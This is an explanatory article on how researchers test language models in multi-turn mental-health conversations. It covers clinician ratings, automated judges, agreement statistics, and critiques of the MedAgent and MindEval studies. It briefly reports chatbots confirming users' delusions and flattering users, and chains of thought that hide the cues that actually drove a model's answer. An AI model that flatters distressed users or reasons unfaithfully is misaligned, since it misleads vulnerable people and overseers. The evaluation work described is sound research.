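# How well language models handle multi-turn mental-health conversations, and whether reasoning helps

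## What the tests measure and what reasoning means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to talk about loneliness, panic, strange beliefs and suicide, often over many messages. Several research groups have tested how the models behave in such conversations. They mostly ask clinicians (licensed mental-health professionals such as psychologists, psychiatrists and therapists) what a good conversation looks like, and measure the models against their answers. The studies examine how far the models fall short of clinicians and whether they do better when they reason before replying.

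### How many people bring distress to chatbots

The most quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post that accompanied changes to how ChatGPT handles distress. OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, for instance through delusions) or mania (abnormally high energy and poor judgement). Around 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million, the figure given in Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025).

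These numbers are rough because rare cases are hard to count. Suppose 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 150 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote and warned that its estimates might change materially. The groups also overlap, so adding them together would count some users more than once.

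OpenAI's user base has since grown, passing one billion active users in July 2026, CTV News reported. By December the company was reporting 1.2 billion a week, a figure that may count some people more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. If the 2025 shares still held, 1.8 million of those 1.2 billion users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. But both the users and the models have changed, so this is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

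Surveys cover a much wider group, most of whom are not close to an emergency. In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). That 19.2% is about 8.2 million people, and it is close to the 19.8% who had received professional counselling. Of those who used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody.

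The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 16% of US adults had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year. In a poll from the week before, reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), only 10% said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The wording probably explains the gap, since looking up symptoms counts under KFF's question but may not count under Pew's. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns, as with a companion, the share was 9%. Use is higher among adults under 30, at 28% in KFF's poll and one in five in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). KFF also found that only 42% of those who had consulted AI about their mental health later followed up with a mental-health professional, who could have corrected a bad answer.

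### Why one good reply proves little

The simplest way to test a model is to send it one alarming message and read the reply. If the message states plainly that the writer wants to die, a decent model will express concern and make a crisis referral, which means directing the writer to a hotline, an emergency service or another person. This test is useful, but it covers only the easiest case.

A test with a single message cannot show whether a model would ask the questions a clinician would. For example, a man might start by asking how to sleep better, mention six messages later that he has lost his job, and ten messages after that remark that his family would manage fine without him. None of these messages is an emergency on its own. A clinician would connect them, and would probably have asked about his mood well before the last one, because the most important information may never come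 out unless somebody asks.

Multi-turn conversations, in which each reply depends on earlier messages, are also difficult to evaluate because of how the models work. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the text of the exchange, including the model's own earlier replies. Suppose the third reply agrees with a frightened user that the neighbours are probably listening through the walls. Researchers call this delusion reinforcement, meaning a reply that confirms or builds on a user's false belief. The agreement is then part of the text from which the model produces its fourth and fifth replies. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, count this sensitivity to accumulated context among the things that make language models harder to evaluate than older medical software. Evaluators often send each case to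 the model in a fresh session so that one case cannot affect the next, but within a conversation they need to measure how earlier messages affect later replies.

Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If a model gives an acceptable reply 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gives twenty acceptable replies in a row is 0.97 to the twentieth power, or 54%. For the reason just given, its errors are unlikely to be independent and may well cluster, so that most conversations go smoothly and a few go badly wrong from some point on. An average over single replies would not show this pattern.

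### The parts of a test

In a typical test, the tested model talks with a simulated patient, usually a second language model playing someone who seeks help. The simulated patient follows a written profile, which might include an age, a diagnosis, recent events, and things to reveal only if asked. Some researchers hire people to play the patient instead. The conversation runs for a set number of messages or until it reaches a natural end.

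Researchers then need a rubric, a written list of criteria with scores attached. A rubric for suicide risk might cover whether the model noticed the warning signs, asked about them directly, and made a crisis referral at a sensible moment. Some rubrics apply to each reply and others to the whole conversation. The choice matters because a whole-conversation score can penalise a model for a question it never asked. A clinician can do the scoring, but more often it is done by an automated judge, a language model that reads the transcript and fills in the rubric.

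Automating both ends makes much larger tests possible. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in which simulated users showed suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The test produced more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages, or around twenty per conversation, which is more than a panel of psychiatrists could have read.

Each part can also distort the result. A simulated patient may be more articulate than a real person in crisis, or disclose too much too easily, which is why McKinney and colleagues say that simulated users typically need validation of their own. Some benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure) avoid the simulated patient by having the tested model respond to prewritten conversations. Models are easy to compare this way because they all respond to the same text, but the test doesn't show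 how a model handles the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

McKinney and colleagues recommend using the same automated judge throughout a study, choosing it from a different family than the tested models because models can strongly prefer their own family's output, and having people check a sample of its scores. Most evaluators reach a model through its API, the access that developers use, without the features of the consumer app. Transluce obtained privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the API and the app differ. Few evaluators can do that, so most results describe the underlying model, and the app that a distressed person uses may behave better or worse.

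### Clinicians as the yardstick

Clinicians' ratings should settle what counts as a good reply, mostly because the alternatives are worse. There is no answer key for a reply to a grieving stranger. Harm to the person is the outcome that matters, but it is rare, slow to appear, and subject to many other influences. Users' own verdicts are easy to collect, but a person with a delusion may be pleased with a chatbot that agrees with it. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice from chatbots called it somewhat or very helpful, and the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter.

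Clinicians disagree with one another, so any test that relies on their judgment reflects that disagreement. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed in 71% to 77% of cases. How good that is depends on how often they would agree by chance.

Suppose two psychologists read the same 100 replies, mark each one acceptable or unacceptable, and match on 74. If each of them marks 80 replies acceptable, then two people marking at random in those proportions would both say "acceptable" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "unacceptable" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this purpose, expresses how much of the remaining room the raters managed to fill:

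kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The psychologists agreed on 74 of the 100 replies, and chance alone would produce about 68 matches. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each psychologist had marked 50 replies acceptable, the same 74 matches would give a kappa of 0.48, because chance would produce only about 50 matches.

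| | Each accepts 80 of 100 | Each accepts 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 67 | 37 |
| Both reject | 7 | 37 |
| They differ | 26 | 26 |
| Observed agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.19 | 0.48 |

In the left-hand column, at least one of the two psychologists objects to 33 replies, but both object to only 7. Safety tests are meant to find replies like these. When most replies are fine, the percentage of agreement alone can therefore make a test look much more reliable than it is. For example, if 5% of replies are dangerous, an automated judge that passes everything will agree with a perfect rater 95% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

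Many rubrics use scales, from 1 to 5 for instance. For these rubrics, researchers report other statistics, such as a weighted kappa or an intraclass correlation coefficient, which measure how closely two raters' scores agree. Simple correlation is a weaker measure, because a judge that always scores one point above the clinicians correlates perfectly with them without ever giving the same score. Such a judge can rank models correctly but is unsuitable for deciding whether a model has passed.

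The clinicians' agreement with each other is also the natural baseline for an automated judge. If two psychiatrists reach a kappa of 0.5, a judge that reaches 0.5 with each of them is doing about as well as a third psychiatrist would, though it may still miss the same problems they do.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. In the older form, the user tells the model to work through the problem step by step. Any language model can do this, with varying success.

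A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. OpenAI released the first widely used example, o1, in September 2024. Developers usually have the model make many attempts at problems, a large share of them in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Training then makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Many reasoning models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before answering. With more effort, the model writes more text, which costs more and makes the user wait longer. The wait matters when the user is in distress.

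Reasoning could plausibly help or hurt in a conversation about suicide, so experiments are needed to find out which. A chain of thought can let the model connect a user's lost sleep, lost job and remark about the family, and choose a question before offering advice. But reasoning training rewards reaching an answer, and a good therapist often holds off from giving one. A long chain of thought could also start from a user's false premise and elaborate on it.

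The experiments have to score the replies because the chain of thought does not reliably show why a model gave its answer. McKinney and colleagues discuss two studies of this problem. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and the final answer often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues that biased models towards wrong answers, and the models frequently justified those answers without mentioning the cues. So even if a chain of thought includes the words "this user may be at risk", that concern may not have shaped the reply.

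### Three claims about reasoning

"Reasoning doesn't help" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a model can reason and still handle these conversations badly. To show this, researchers need only find reasoning models that score badly on a sound test, without comparing them with anything else. But the claim is weak, because reasoning could help considerably and still fall short. For example, a reasoning model that handles half of its conversations acceptably might have managed only a third without its chain of thought.

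To claim that reasoning adds nothing, one has to know how the model would have done without it. The best comparison tests the same model on the same simulated patients with reasoning on and off, several times each because a model's output varies from run to run. If reasoning can't be switched on and off, researchers can compare a closely matched pair, such as two versions that one developer made from the same base model at about the same time. Comparing a 2026 reasoning model with a 2024 model without reasoning is close to useless because so much else differs. For example, training aimed at distress can change results enormously even between versions of the same model. OpenAI reported that an autumn 2025 update to GPT-5 raised its score on a set of difficult mental-health conversations from 27% to 92%.

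A claim of no effect also needs a large enough sample, because a study can find no significant difference even when a real one exists. Suppose a model fails in 20 of 100 conversations with reasoning and in 20 of another 100 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs to about 11 percentage points either way, so the data would be compatible with reasoning having cut failures by half. Running both versions on the same patients usually narrows the interval, and adding more conversations certainly will.

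The claim that reasoning does harm is the strongest of the three. It requires the same matched comparison, with the reasoning version scoring worse by more than run-to-run variation can explain, preferably in more than one model. How the versions are matched determines what the lower score can be attributed to. Switching reasoning off in a single model isolates the effect of writing the chain of thought. Comparing a reasoning model with a related model that wasn't trained to reason also includes the effects of whatever else the training changed, such as the tone of its replies. Comparing low with high reasoning effort tests only whether more reasoning is worse than less, since a model at low effort may still be reasoning.

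## The Georgia Tech study of two reasoning models

In *Reasoning Is Not All You Need*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2025) at the Georgia Institute of Technology had two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, hold 2,284 conversations with simulated patients. By the researchers' scoring, both models mostly fell short of good communication, and they named exactly the right diagnosis less than a third of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores don't describe current models. But the title makes a claim about reasoning in general, and how far the results support it depends on the study's design.

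Chandra and colleagues presented the paper in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. They kept the main result in the conference abstract but worded it more carefully. In May 2025 they had written that the models struggled with "advanced diagnostic capabilities". In the later abstract they specified precise, or "hard", diagnosis, which means naming the exact condition. The models were much better at identifying the general area.

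### Turning an exam question into a patient

The researchers call these conversations sensemaking. The user wants to work out what their symptoms mean and what to do about them, so the test resembles a first consultation more than a course of therapy or a chat about loneliness. In MedAgent, the software that generates the conversations, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, plays the patient, and o1 or R1 asks the questions.

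Chandra and colleagues based each patient on one of 181 mental-health cases from MedQA, a collection of US medical board exam questions. They used GPT-4o to find the cases and had people check the selection. They split each case into atomic facts, statements containing one piece of information each, and kept the diagnosis as the answer key.

They then made five versions of each case, each with a patient high in one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). An agreeable patient goes along with suggestions and may hide doubts, while one high in neuroticism worries, lists many symptoms and asks for reassurance. Patients also differ in health literacy. Those at the basic level struggle with medical terms and rarely use more specific words than "pain" or "sick", while those at the advanced level can describe when a symptom began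 and what triggers it.

GPT-4o chose the last two ingredients, the patient's intention and goal, from short lists. The intention could be to understand medical information, get lifestyle advice or tailor their care, and the goal could be comfort, better functioning or a longer life. The goals fit awkwardly because they come from a study of hospital patients at high risk of dying, and few people who ask a chatbot about panic attacks are choosing between comfort and a longer life.

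The patient reveals at most two of the facts in the opening message. After each question, GPT-4o searches the list for up to three facts that answer it and puts them into the patient's style of speech. If it finds none and the question concerns the patient's history or symptoms, the patient answers no or claims not to know. The researchers call this a closed-world assumption, meaning that anything the exam question leaves out is assumed not to have happened. If the question instead concerns feelings or next steps, the patient says yes.

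A model therefore has to ask for what it needs to know. But exam writers include only what a candidate needs, so GPT-4o, playing the patient, may wrongly answer no to a sensible question about anything else. GPT-4o is also told to agree with any diagnosis the model states. Real patients object to diagnoses that sound wrong, and a good clinician learns from the objection, but o1 and R1 never get the chance to do so.

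### Five stages and a second model in the loop

The tested models also follow a script. MedAgent takes each conversation through five stages: fostering the relationship, gathering information, providing information (in practice, a diagnosis), making decisions and responding to emotions. Chandra and colleagues adapted these stages from a model of how doctors talk with patients.

On every turn, GPT-4o extracts any new facts from the patient's latest message and adds them to a running list. The tested model then decides whether to stay in the current stage, but after five turns in one stage the software moves on regardless. Next, the tested model writes three possible messages. GPT-4o discards any that repeat something in the tested model's earlier messages, and the software picks one of the rest at random. If none are left, the conversation moves to the next stage.

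So the patient may receive the weakest of three replies. More seriously, the prompt for o1 and R1 includes the patient's latest message, the model's own earlier messages and GPT-4o's list of facts, but not the patient's earlier messages. If a patient hesitated before saying that things at home were fine, the list would probably leave out the hesitation. In an ordinary chatbot, the model would still have the patient's original words.

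The instructions also restrict what the models can say. Each message should be concise and contain no more than one question. The models must cover the diagnosis in a single message and then move on no matter what. The advice that follows may cover only lifestyle and other non-clinical changes.

### A child who dislikes gym class

In the paper's sample conversation, the patient is a schoolchild with basic health literacy and high conscientiousness. The child begins by saying that, according to their mother, they have been causing trouble in class. They dislike cleaning up or reading aloud for the teacher, and they don't want to do gym class but still play the same games at recess. The assigned personality conflicts with the case, since high conscientiousness implies self-discipline and this child resists tidying up.

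The model asks a good question about what feels different at recess, and the child answers that gym has rules and people watching. The model then asks whether the child's heart races or stomach tightens in gym class. A child who dreads an audience might well have these signs of anxiety, but GPT-4o finds no matching fact, so it applies the closed-world rule and the child says no. When the model asks about emotions, the child reports feeling judged, and more frustrated than nervous.

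At this point the model suggests that the child's frustration may point to oppositional defiant disorder, a childhood condition marked by persistent anger and defiance towards adults. The child agrees, as the instructions require, so the question that might have distinguished defiance from anxiety gets an automatic answer. The printed excerpt, which omits some messages, contains no question from the model about how the child behaves at home or how long this has gone on. Clinicians normally look for a pattern lasting at least six months.

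The model then suggests that the child ask to do warm-ups their own way before joining the group, which is concrete and kind. When it asks how confident the child feels about telling the teacher, the child says they aren't confident and would rather keep quiet and hope things work out. In its last reply, the model praises the child for a great first step. A school counsellor would have noticed that the plan had just failed, and might have suggested that the mother speak to the teacher. This failure seems to come from the model, although the script had reached its final stage by then.

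### Communication, diagnosis and readability

Chandra and colleagues scored the conversations with a set of measures called MultiSenseEval, mostly using an automated judge. Three of the measures concern communication and come from the Health Belief Model, a psychological theory of why people act on health advice. They rate how well the model explained the patient's likelihood of having a health problem (perceived susceptibility), the seriousness of the consequences (perceived severity), and how much the suggested action would help (perceived benefits). Each is scored from 1 (very poor) to 4 (very good). Conversation flow uses the same scale and measures how well the model covered the stages in order without contradicting itself.

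Exact accuracy counts a diagnosis as correct only if it matches the condition in the answer key, while broad accuracy also accepts a related condition. If a patient has post-traumatic stress disorder, a diagnosis of anxiety is correct only under broad accuracy. SMOG is a readability formula that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text.

| Measure | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
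|---|---|---|
| Perceived susceptibility (1–4) | 2.45 | 2.59 |
| Perceived severity (1–4) | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| Perceived benefits (1–4) | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Conversation flow (1–4) | 3.53 | 3.49 |
| Exact diagnosis | 31.1% | 31.2% |
| Broad diagnosis | 68.4% | 64.4% |
| SMOG reading level | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Messages per conversation, both sides | 19.1 | 13.7 |

The May 2025 version contains two small errors. According to the text, both models averaged below 3 on every communication measure, but R1 scored 3.04 for perceived benefits. The text also states that R1 had the longer conversations, while the accompanying table shows that o1 did. The message counts for the separate stages support the table, adding up to about 19 for o1 and about 14 for R1.

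A communication score near 2.5 is hard to interpret because the rubric mixes content with tone. A model scores 2 if it is warm and engaging but gives no information on topics such as severity, and 3 if it gives basic information without much empathy. A warm reply with basic information fits neither description. The researchers' reading of R1's worst conversations suggests that content was the weak point, because R1 stayed supportive but said little that was specific to the patient. For example, it suggested phone reminders and labelled containers to someone with memory lapses but didn't explain how much they would help.

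A higher score may not always mean a better conversation. Someone already terrified of losing their mind may not need to hear more about how serious psychosis can be, and a clinician might leave that for later. None of the measures directly covers suicide risk. In one of R1's low-scoring conversations, the patient had persistent thoughts about not wanting to be alive. R1 named moderate-to-severe depression and recommended a therapist who could help with a safety plan. The researchers criticize the reply for not explaining the patient's susceptibility. A safety test would have checked whether R1 asked directly about suicide and how urgently it pointed to help.

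The models were almost equally accurate on exact diagnosis, with about 355 correct answers for o1 and 356 for R1 out of 1,142 each. Gathering information took 7.6 messages with o1 and 3.9 with R1, counting the patient's messages, so o1 asked about two more questions per patient without improving on R1's exact accuracy. The extra questions may have helped with broad accuracy, where o1 led by four percentage points. That lead is only just statistically significant by the usual test, which treats up to ten versions of one exam case as unrelated patients.

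The 31% partly reflects strict scoring. In another conversation, R1 said the patient might have bipolar disorder or schizophrenia and advised getting a professional diagnosis. Such caution is sensible after a few messages, but a reply that names two possibilities can hardly match a single answer exactly.

Having to ask for the facts probably lowered the figure too. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported in 2026 that 21 models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, though they did poorly at the earlier steps. Those cases came from general medicine, so the gap between 90% and 31% doesn't show how much having to ask lowered the score. The gap is consistent with *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), which tested ten models and found that strong diagnostic reasoning did not guarantee good information gathering.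 Giving o1 and R1 the complete exam cases would have shown how often they failed because they lacked facts.

The readability result is the most reliable because it comes from a formula and needs no judge. Health organisations recommend a SMOG level between 6 and 8. Even patients with basic health literacy got messages averaging about 11 from o1 and 13 from R1. Part of the excess comes from the names of disorders, since long words raise the score. The messages would still be hard to read for someone who can only describe their symptoms as feeling sick.

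### Differences between patients

Chandra and colleagues report that the models did better with agreeable patients, but their results only partly support this. Among patients with advanced health literacy, R1 scored about 7% lower with those high in neuroticism than with agreeable ones on all three communication measures. Among patients with basic health literacy, however, R1's susceptibility and severity scores were highest for those high in neuroticism, and its exact diagnoses were least accurate for agreeable ones. Each group had roughly 80 to 135 patients, so some of these differences are probably noise.

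Both models explained the benefits of their advice less well to patients high in neuroticism than to agreeable ones, at both levels of literacy. The gap was large for o1, which scored 2.41 with patients high in neuroticism and 2.85 with agreeable ones at basic literacy, and 2.47 and 2.84 at advanced literacy. Patients high in neuroticism worry more and seek more reassurance, so they would arguably benefit most from such an explanation.

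Patients' health literacy affected R1's diagnoses more than o1's. R1 got the broad diagnosis right for 61% of patients with basic literacy and 67% of those with advanced literacy, while o1's accuracy hardly changed. This may be because o1 asked more questions, which should help most when a patient can't describe a symptom precisely.

With 181 cases, five personalities and two levels of literacy, there are 1,810 possible patients for each model, but the dataset contains only 1,142. The researchers removed faulty output and incomplete conversations. The published percentages imply that about 74% of the possible patients high in conscientiousness remain, but only 47% of those high in neuroticism. If the researchers ran every combination, patients high in neuroticism were the most likely to be removed, and the scores don't reflect whatever went wrong in their conversations.

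### Why longer conversations scored lower

Several scores fell as conversations got longer, though flow and readability improved. When R1 sent 10 to 15 messages instead of 5, its susceptibility score dropped by 12.8%, its severity score by 6.7% and its exact diagnostic accuracy by 29.6%. These percentages appear to be relative, so a 29.6% drop would take a model from 33 correct diagnoses in 100 to 23. o1's scores fell by 4.8% on susceptibility and 8.0% on benefits.

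The tested model, not the researchers, largely determined when a conversation ended, so a puzzling case could produce both a long conversation and a wrong diagnosis. Worse results in longer conversations therefore don't necessarily mean that the models lose track of earlier messages. Conversations with 10 to 15 messages from the model were also unusual for R1, which averaged only about seven.

The order of the stages is another problem for this explanation. MedAgent has the model give its diagnosis partway through, and nearly half of the messages in an average R1 conversation come afterwards, so they can't have caused a wrong diagnosis. Since neither model rereads the patient's earlier words, we can also learn little from the results about how a growing transcript affects a model. Measuring that effect requires experiments in which the researchers control the transcript's length.

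### How the researchers checked the judge

Four graduate students with a background in computer science and digital mental-health research checked the automated judge on 100 conversations. They were not acting as clinicians. For each measure, two of them saw the conversation with the judge's score and explanation, and marked whether they agreed.

The students approved 93.5% of the judge's decisions on exact diagnosis and 90% on broad diagnosis. They approved around 87% on severity, benefits and flow, and 79% on susceptibility. Chandra and colleagues call these figures correlations, but they are approval rates. People who see a score next to a plausible explanation tend to accept it. If the students had scored the same conversations without seeing the judge's answer, their scores might often have differed from the judge's by a point. The percentages also aren't corrected for chance agreement,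 unlike kappa.

This criticism applies least to the figures for exact diagnosis, since checking a diagnosis mostly involves comparing two names. Rating how well a model conveyed the seriousness of a patient's condition takes much more judgement, so the study needed independent scores from clinicians for that measure.

### Whether reasoning was the problem

The results support the title's literal claim that reasoning is not enough, since two reasoning models did poorly on several measures. In a summary on a co-author's website, Chandra and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing "failure modes that pure reasoning cannot address". To show that, they would have to vary the amount of reasoning and find that the failures remained.

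In the May 2025 experiments, only reasoning models asked the questions. The researchers chose them because they expected that testing hypotheses and moving between stages would require advanced reasoning. That was reasonable, but it left the study without a non-reasoning model for comparison. GPT-4o was already running in the same software and could have asked the questions too. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a closer match for R1, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model. Later researchers have run such controlled comparisons on other tests.

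GPT-4o's part in the pipeline makes even the modest claim less certain. When R1 overlooked something a patient had mentioned earlier, GPT-4o may have left it out of its list of facts. When R1's advice lacked detail, the instruction to be concise may have been the cause. The scores measure two models and a script working together, which is quite different from what people use when they open a chatbot app.

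The results also don't show that the models do worse than clinicians, because no clinician held the same conversations. A psychiatrist in the models' place would have had to name a disorder after typing a handful of questions to a patient who denies most of what the exam question didn't mention. A careful psychiatrist might refuse. MedAgent's instructions allow a refusal, in the form of a set apology, but it would count as a wrong diagnosis. No one knows whether a psychiatrist would score 31% or 80% under these rules.

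Like the Georgia Tech study, *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning did not guarantee better scores. Its authors tested twelve models with a framework they designed with clinical psychologists.

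## MindEval and MentalHealthBench, two benchmarks built with clinicians

No clinician rated the Georgia Tech conversations. Clinicians did work on the scoring criteria for MindEval, which the digital-health company Sword Health released in November 2025, and for OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, from September 2026. Four psychologists also scored 60 MindEval conversations, so the automated judge's scores can be compared with theirs.

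Both makers have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and the models behind it. None of the twelve models Sword Health tested is its own, but the company is developing mental-health models, according to Pombal's *Inside MindEval*, a company post that accompanies the paper. It therefore benefits if other companies' models score low. It did release the code, prompts and psychologists' ratings, so outsiders can repeat the test with another judge.

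### Fifty patients, a therapist and a judge

Pombal and colleagues use language models to play the patient and to do the scoring. In the main experiment, the tested model acted as the therapist, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the patient and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. Anthropic made both Claude models and one of the tested models.

Each simulated patient begins as a list of attributes, such as profession, living situation, sleep, conversational style and symptom severity. A script draws these from a large pool and avoids impossible combinations, like a single person who lives with a spouse. GPT-5 Chat then writes a four-paragraph backstory that leads from the patient's early life to their reason for seeking help now. The researchers added the backstory because patients built from attributes alone turned into stock characters, such as anxious lawyers who always sounded ominous.

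About half of the 50 patients have severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. Around a fifth had emotionally absent parents, and another fifth have had money trouble. Smaller groups lost a partner, grew up as part of a visible minority, or were rejected over their sexuality or gender identity. These groups overlap, and their sizes reflect the researchers' choices, not how common such histories are.

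The simulated patient is told to write short messages without polished self-analysis, and is allowed to disagree, change the subject or lose interest. This is a clear improvement on the Georgia Tech patients, who had to accept whatever diagnosis they heard. The tested model also has more freedom, because no software moves it from stage to stage. It receives a brief description of its role and a summary of the patient's background and symptoms, but not the backstory or the rubric. Chatbot users don't supply a clinical summary, so the test is easier than ordinary use in this respect.

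The patient opens with "Hello", and 20 more messages follow, ten from each side. The conversation stops there, whether or not it has reached a natural end. It takes about 20 minutes when a person plays the patient. Every tested model holds a new conversation with each of the 50 patients, so developers can't train a model on the transcripts in advance, as they could if the conversations were prewritten.

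The judge reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 6 on each of five criteria. A model's final score is the average of these scores across all its conversations.

| Criterion | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | Correct use of therapeutic knowledge, suited to this patient |
| Ethical and professional conduct | Proper boundaries and respectful, inclusive behaviour |
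| Assessment and response | Understanding of what the patient says, and replies that adapt to it |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | A collaborative relationship with the patient |
| AI-specific communication quality | Few of the faults typical of chatbots, such as stock phrases of validation, constant apologies, hedging, long-windedness and invented details |

The researchers drew on the American Psychological Association's guidelines for supervising human clinicians and on earlier work on scoring therapy transcripts. They added the criterion on AI-specific communication themselves.

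### Psychologists in the patient's chair

To test how realistic the simulated patients were, Pombal and colleagues hired ten psychologists to play patients from 20 of the profiles. Each psychologist chatted by text for 25 minutes with a therapist model that Sword Health keeps private. The researchers then took 432 of the psychologists' messages and had GPT-5 Chat write a message for the same patient at the same point in the conversation, using the full MindEval prompt and three shortened versions. The shortest version was a one-sentence description of the role.

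They then converted every message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and style. They used a technique called t-SNE to plot the embeddings as points on a flat map. Messages from the full prompt were closer to the psychologists' messages than those from any reduced prompt, at an average distance of 40.48. That number has no unit, and t-SNE distorts longer distances to keep near neighbours together, so the distances are useful only for ranking the four prompts.

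The result is convincing as a ranking of prompts. Without instructions on style, GPT-5 Chat wrote messages almost ten times as long as the psychologists'. Given only the one-sentence role, it drifted into reflections that a therapist might offer. The full prompt also ranked first when the researchers used a different embedding model and when other models played the patient, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which the main experiment used.

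However, the replies in one part of the map came mostly from the psychologists. These were short, guarded replies in which the patient accepts or refuses something in a few words. The psychologists who later scored the conversations noticed the same gap. One wrote that the simulated patient "often felt too easy to work with", since it disclosed things quickly and took suggestions at once. A model that gives advice too early therefore meets less resistance than it would from most people, so its score may be too high.

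The check also compares single messages rather than how a conversation develops, and the psychologists who act as patients know how therapy is supposed to go. *K-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark of high-risk conversations, compares its simulated patients with real exchanges between people and AI, which is a better standard.

### How far the psychologists agreed

To check the judge, Pombal and colleagues had GPT-5 Chat play 20 patients, each of whom talked with three models: GPT-5 Chat itself, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Four psychologists scored all 60 conversations. The researchers then used two statistics to compare the psychologists' scores with each other and with the judge's.

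The first is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of conversations and asks whether two raters put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if the raters order everything identically, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Sixty conversations make 1,770 pairs.

The second statistic compares only conversations with the same patient. The researchers call it mean interaction-level pairwise system accuracy, or MIPSA. For each patient, it is the share of pairs of models that both raters put in the same order, and these shares are then averaged:

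MIPSA = (1 ÷ K) × the sum, over all K patients, of (pairs on which the raters agree ÷ all pairs)

With C models there are C × (C − 1) ÷ 2 pairs for each patient, so three models make three pairs. Suppose a psychologist and the judge score three conversations with one patient like this:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Judge | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

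The psychologist and the judge both prefer A to B and A to C, but the psychologist prefers B to C, while the judge prefers C. They agree on two of the three pairs, which gives 0.67 for this patient. If they agreed on all three pairs for a second patient, the average over the two patients would be 0.83. Two raters who ordered the models at random would average 0.5. Like simple correlation, the measure doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall.

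The researchers published both statistics for every pair of raters:

| Raters | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy (MIPSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists 1 and 2 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Psychologists 1 and 3 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Psychologists 1 and 4 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Psychologists 2 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Psychologists 2 and 4 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Psychologists 3 and 4 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Judge and psychologist 1 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
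| Judge and psychologist 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Judge and psychologist 3 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Judge and psychologist 4 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Judge and the psychologists' average | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Pombal and colleagues describe the agreement among the psychologists as moderate to high, apart from psychologist 2, a description they borrow from machine translation research, where a tau between 0.2 and 0.4 is common. The comparison shows that such figures are normal when people judge text, but not that they are good enough for judging therapy. The six pairs of psychologists have an average tau of 0.24. Leaving ties aside, two psychologists who read the same two conversations would disagree about which was better 38% of the time.

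Some of the agreement between psychologists is hard to distinguish from chance. With 60 conversations, two raters scoring at random would get a tau between −0.17 and 0.17 about 95% of the time, and psychologist 2's tau with each of the other three falls inside that range. With 20 patients and three models, random raters would usually get a pairwise accuracy between 0.36 and 0.64, and four of the six pairs of psychologists fall inside that range. Excluding psychologist 2 would raise the average tau to 0.34. But nothing suggests that psychologist 2 was less competent than the others, and a fifth psychologist might well have agreed with psychologist 2.

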